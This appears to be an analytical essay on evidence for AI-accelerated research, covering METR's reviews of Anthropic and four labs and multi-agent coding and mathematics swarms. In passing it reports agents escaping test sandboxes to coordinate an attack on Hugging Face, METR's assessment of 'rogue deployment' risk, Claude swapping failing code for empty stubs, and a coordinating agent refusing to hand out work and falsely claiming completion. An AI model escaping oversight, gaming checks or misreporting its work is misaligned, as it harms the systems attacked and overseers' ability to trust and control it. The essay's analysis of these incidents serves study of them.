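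His argument is reasonable for training methods but weaker for scores and dates. A list of each model's AECI score and the date it finished training would tell competitors little about how to build such a model, but it would let outsiders repeat the most important calculation. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the headline, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

METR disclosed two other complications, according to Bot Mutiny. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

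Even the full evidence would mostly concern tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration may not extend beyond such tasks to messier work. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's on its agents' everyday work. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents show the same weakness on real work that he found at OpenAI.

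A second METR document shows how much a public summary can leave out. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read both the report Anthropic published in August and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

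The public statement was defensible because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report more sharply, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions.

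### Four companies at once

METR had already examined unreleased models at four companies in the spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR explains in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it gained access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used them. According to Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on the project, each company received a private report, and the public report summarises the findings from all four in more than 300 pages.

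METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could escape human oversight. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. A test of one model can show whether it has the necessary skills, but whether a deployment would go unnoticed also depends on the company's monitoring and the access it gives its agents. METR could study both because it had information from inside the companies.

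The exercise also produced rare evidence of how far internal models were ahead of public ones. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, says all four companies confirmed they had shared their best models. METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. That was nine to thirteen weeks after the dates in the assessment window, so the companies' internal models were probably no more than about three months ahead. At its usual pace, the frontier gains about 3.5 points on the ECI in three months.

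This limit applies to the spring of 2026. "Publicly documented" models include some that most people couldn't use, such as Mythos Preview, which had a public system card by then. A comparison with only the models on general sale might have shown a longer lead.

Redactions were much less of a problem than in the Anthropic study. METR said that, except where noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. But according to the summary, any company could have left the project without public notice, so readers can't know whether another developer took part and withdrew, and the four that remained may have been the ones with the least to hide.

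The Frontier Risk Report covers a single month, so it can't show how fast the companies were improving. The Anthropic assessment covers several years of progress but only one company. If METR later ran the same tests on the same four companies' best internal models, it could compare the companies' gains directly, and release dates would no longer affect the result.

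## What can one model's multi-agent run show about coordination?

None of the tasks in METR's original study involved other agents, so its trend isn't direct evidence about multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and exchange work or messages. A model could become much better at long tasks without becoming any better at working with copies of itself.

To measure progress in coordination, someone would have to give the same projects to several generations of models from several developers under the same conditions. Developers usually publish a demonstration instead, in which many copies of one model work on a single large project. A demonstration can prove that something is possible, but readers have to work out how much of the success is due to the model.

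### Three software projects

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

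Sumner divided the work into about 50 workflows, which Anthropic's Claude Code ran as loops. In a typical loop, one copy of Claude wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. After 11 days, the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. At the prices outside customers pay, the work would have cost about $165,000.

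Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began undoing each other's work in Git, the system that stores versions of the code. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude edit the workflows when something went wrong. The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, and his team has since fixed them.

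Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Anthropic therefore trusts the port enough to ship it to customers, although it could still have faults that nobody has noticed.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the second project, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler is a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. Carlini's harness was a simple loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished the previous one, and no agent was in charge. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

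The compiler also has serious limits. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient code than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with every optimisation off. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, whose work includes the LLVM compiler and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

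Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, ran the third and largest project. Wilson Lin, the engineer responsible, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. He told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. The agents used OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2. Nobody could steer them during a run, so the engineers redesigned the system and rewrote its instructions between runs.

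Outsiders reported different results. The blog emsh.cat reported 34 errors when its author tried to compile the browser, and none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. But Willison saw it load Wikipedia, GitHub and CNN, a little slowly and with JavaScript disabled by one of the agents. Both accounts can be accurate, because Cursor let its agents save code with small errors, so some part of the browser was likely to be broken at any given moment. Cursor allowed this because insisting on perfect code had brought the whole system to a halt. The agents also borrowed some components that they should have written themselves. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

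| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, pre-release | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Harness | Claude Code workflows | Loop that restarts Claude Code | Cursor's own, with planners and workers |
| Agents at the peak | about 64 | 16 | about 2,000 |
| Length | 11 days | 2 weeks | about a week |
| Scale or cost | $165,000 | just under $20,000 | trillions of tokens |
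| Human help | One engineer monitored the agents and had the workflows changed | One researcher built and improved the tests | Engineers redesigned the system between runs |
| Main weakness | 19 known regressions, since fixed | Inefficient output, new features broke old ones | Many saved versions did not compile |

Of the three projects, only the compiler has results from several models, because Carlini has used it to test the whole Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This is useful evidence of progress between generations, but it covers one developer and one task, and Carlini gives the budget only for the last attempt.

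Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company moved ten code packages to new languages within a month, using Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the same kind of workflow as the Bun port. It would help to know how many attempts failed, but ten finished migrations make it unlikely that Sumner simply got lucky with Bun.

### Swarms in mathematics and science

Some groups of agents, often called swarms, have worked on research instead of software. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two prominent results in mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of those points, and Claude raised the figure to more than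 66%. It produced over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents that it had started.

In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents produced a proof that a smooth outside force can make a solution become infinite in finite time. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, almost 190 times as many as the Bun port. When Gusev and Bernal Neira published their paper later that month, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report.

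Both results are impressive, but neither shows how much coordination contributed. The sixty agents may have found a route that one agent would have missed, or one agent with the same number of tokens might have found it a few weeks later. The mathematics is equally valuable either way, but only the first case would be progress in coordination.

Gusev and Bernal Neira had started running their own swarms before OpenAI's announcement, using coding agents that anyone can buy. They gave the agents a topic, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months, so we can't calculate a success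 rate. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months, so this kind of work did not depend on the newest model.

In the most worrying case, nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environments of a security test and turned an online service into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No engineer had designed a harness for this, so the models must have had some ability to coordinate. But the agents all came from one company's tests, and the board gave them a shared place to exchange messages, which is much of what a harness normally does, so the same models might have achieved far less without it.

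### A better model or a better harness?

At least four things could explain a successful run: a better model, a better harness, more tokens, or a task that is easy to divide. In these projects several of them usually changed at once.

Cursor and Carlini both had to stop two agents from choosing the same job. In Cursor's first multi-agent system, agents recorded what they were doing in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's system, which worked with 16 agents, also used locks, but each job had its own small file, and if two agents claimed the same job, Git forced the second to pick another.

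Because both the model and the design were different, the comparison doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was better at coordinating than the models Cursor had used, or whether many small files work better than one shared file.

The changes within Cursor's project are more informative. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the designs that failed. After the shared file, Cursor tried a fixed sequence in which one agent planned, another was responsible for carrying out the plan, workers did the tasks and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many of the problems, but the slowest worker held everyone up. Next, Cursor gave one agent nearly all the responsibility for planning, supervising and merging. That agent began to pause at random, refuse to hand out work and claim it had finished when it hadn't.

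In the final design, planners divide the project into jobs and can appoint other planners for parts of it. Each worker does one job on its own copy of the code and sends back a report. Workers don't communicate with each other and have no information about the rest of the system. With this design, hundreds of agents could work on the same code. Cursor made these changes over a few months, with models of roughly the same generation, so much of the gain probably came from the harness. According to Lin, "The harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more."

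The model appears to matter too. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused over long periods, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He gives no success rates, so we can't tell how large the difference was. A harness can also make up for such a weakness. Stopping early does little harm in Carlini's loop, which immediately starts another session.

### Tasks that are easy to divide

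The task can make coordination look easy or impossible. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so running 16 agents was no better than running one.

Carlini solved this by changing the tests. His new program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. The model was the same, but 16 agents were useful only after the change.

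A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much the division of a task matters. If a share $p$ of the work can be split perfectly among $N$ agents and the rest has to happen one step at a time, the work goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Sixty-four agents finish a task that is 95% divisible 15 times as fast as one agent, but they finish a task that is 50% divisible only twice as fast, and adding thousands more would hardly help. Cursor's twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three, as if about 37% of their work had to happen one step at a time. If that share had stayed the same, even 2,000 agents would have been less than three times as fast as one.

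People did much of the work of dividing up the tasks. Sumner decided to split Bun into about 100 packages, and the agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors package by package. A later version of Cursor's browser also used many self-contained packages, and its agents got several times as much done because they spent less time waiting for code to compile.

The three projects were also unusually easy to check. Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. The compiler's output could be compared with GCC's, and a browser has to follow detailed public specifications. Agents on projects like these can discover their own mistakes. Good results there are weaker evidence about projects where agents have to agree on what the customer wants, or where mistakes stay hidden for months.

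### A two-by-two test

To separate the model from the harness, we need to test every combination of the two. Suppose a company has an old and a new model, and an old and a new harness. It runs each combination 40 times on a set of projects, with the same token budget for every run, and gets these invented success rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 20% | 50% |
| **New model** | 25% | 55% |

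A launch announcement would probably compare the old model in the old harness with the new model in the new one. Success rises from 20% to 55%, and readers would naturally credit the new model with a gain of 35 points. The other two cells show that this is wrong. The average effect of changing the model is

$$\frac{(25-20) + (55-50)}{2} = 5 \text{ points}$$

and the average effect of changing the harness is

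$$\frac{(50-20) + (55-25)}{2} = 30 \text{ points}$$

Six sevenths of the gain comes from the harness. A competitor may be able to copy the harness in weeks, while matching a record-setting model usually takes months.

Each combination needs many runs. With 40 runs per combination, the standard error of each effect is about 7 points, if the runs are independent. The 95% interval for the harness is then 16 to 44 points, so its effect is clear. The interval for the model is −9 to 19 points, so the new model might be no better than the old one. With three runs per combination, the standard error would be about 27 points, and the company couldn't be sure that even the harness had helped.

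This explains why people run such tests on small tasks. At the price of Carlini's compiler, 160 runs would cost $3.2 million, and at the price of the Bun port, more than $26 million. A single large run is a sensible use of a limited budget if the aim is to find out what is possible, but it can't be used to estimate reliability, particularly if people restart or repair the run whenever it goes wrong.

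The effects of model and harness may not simply add up. Suppose the old model had scored only 22% in the new harness, with the other three results unchanged. The new harness would then add 2 points for the old model and 30 for the new one. Asking whether the model or the harness caused the success would make no sense, because the new model can use a harness that the old one could not. Engineers often adjust a harness to suit one model, which makes results like this more likely. A fair test should therefore include several harnesses, with at least one built for each model. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from a difference of this kind.

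### The same number of tokens

Researchers should also compare a swarm with a single agent given the same number of tokens. Lin says Cursor originally asked whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times as much useful work. He reports that the amount of text the agents process grows in proportion to the size of the system. This only partly answers the question, since agents can process ten times as much text without finishing ten times as much work.

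Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and a swarm of 16 agents solves it 60% of the time. The swarm looks six times as good. But if a single agent made 16 separate attempts and a test suite picked out any correct answer, it would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{16} = 81\%$$

The swarm did worse than repeated attempts would have done at the same cost. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems, so the 81% estimate for repeated attempts is too high. Repeated attempts are still the right kind of comparison, because otherwise we would credit coordination with gains that extra attempts alone can achieve.

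Repeated attempts are a poor comparison for a project like Bun, where one agent can't keep half a million lines of code in its working memory. A better control is one agent that works through the same list of jobs in order, with the same reviews and the same total budget. If it eventually produces an equally good port, the swarm's advantage is speed, not the ability to reach a result that one agent never could. Speed can still matter a great deal, since Sumner's team would not have stopped other work on Bun for a year.

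*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system, using equal token budgets. It covers 180 combinations of model, task and system, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some of the multi-agent systems the agents worked independently, in some they talked to each other, and in some one agent directed the others.

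The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a system with one agent in charge scored 81% higher than a single agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30% would become 54%. On web research, agents that talked to each other did about 9% better. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent system did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Mistakes also spread much more when the agents worked independently than when one agent checked the others' work.

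Coordination helped less when the single agent was already good. Once the single agent's success rate on a task reached about 45%, adding more agents usually improved results little or made them worse. If this holds for newer models, a harness that produces a large gain today may produce none on the same tasks a year later. But the study's tasks are tiny compared with building a compiler or a browser. As models improve, people will also give them projects that no single agent can finish, where the single agent's success rate starts again near zero.

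The study covers three companies' models, so the importance of the task is unlikely to be specific to one model family. This finding also fits the software projects, where agents made rapid progress on separate bugs but got stuck when their work all depended on fixing the same one. The study is much better evidence than the demonstrations of when several agents help, though the demonstrations are better evidence of how large a project agents can complete.

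### Days of running

Companies also often report how long their agents worked. Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer who tests the company's models, told Fortune that long-running agents are an important frontier, and pointed to the length of task a system can complete autonomously and coherently. The length of a completed task can be good evidence of ability, but the number of hours an agent was active is much weaker evidence because the harness largely determines it.

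Carlini's loop had no end, so his agents would have run for a month if he had let them, although one stopped its own loop by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it. He found that Claude can't track time and will spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. Improvements like this make runs shorter, so a company that advertised its longest runs would be favoring a worse system.

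Sumner's figures show that activity can be a misleading measure of progress. At one point his agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, and none of it worked yet. Later, the machine froze for minutes at a time because he had forgotten to raise a limit on its disk speed, and the 11 days include those freezes.

With many agents, it isn't even clear which time to report. The table multiplies each run's length by its largest reported number of agents, which gives an upper limit for the total agent time:

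| Run | Elapsed time | Agents | Agent-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 5,400 |
| Bun port | 11 days | 64 | 17,000 |
| Cursor's browser | 1 week | 2,000 | 340,000 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 10,000 | 880,000 |

The projects rank in the opposite order by elapsed time and by agent time. The compiler took the longest but used the least agent time, while the Navier–Stokes proof took less than four days but used as much as 100 years of agent time. Neither column measures difficulty, which METR judges by how long a task takes humans.

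Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. This doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 has a time horizon of 6,000 hours, because the estimate is one person's guess about a single project, which needed several repairs along the way.

The individual jobs were also far smaller than the project. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so spreading the 6,000 hours evenly gives about four hours of human work per file. Fable 5's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, already had an 80% horizon of about four hours. So the port may not have required any single agent to work beyond the range METR had already measured. The new result was that a harness, a very good test suite and an attentive engineer could turn thousands of such jobs into one working program.
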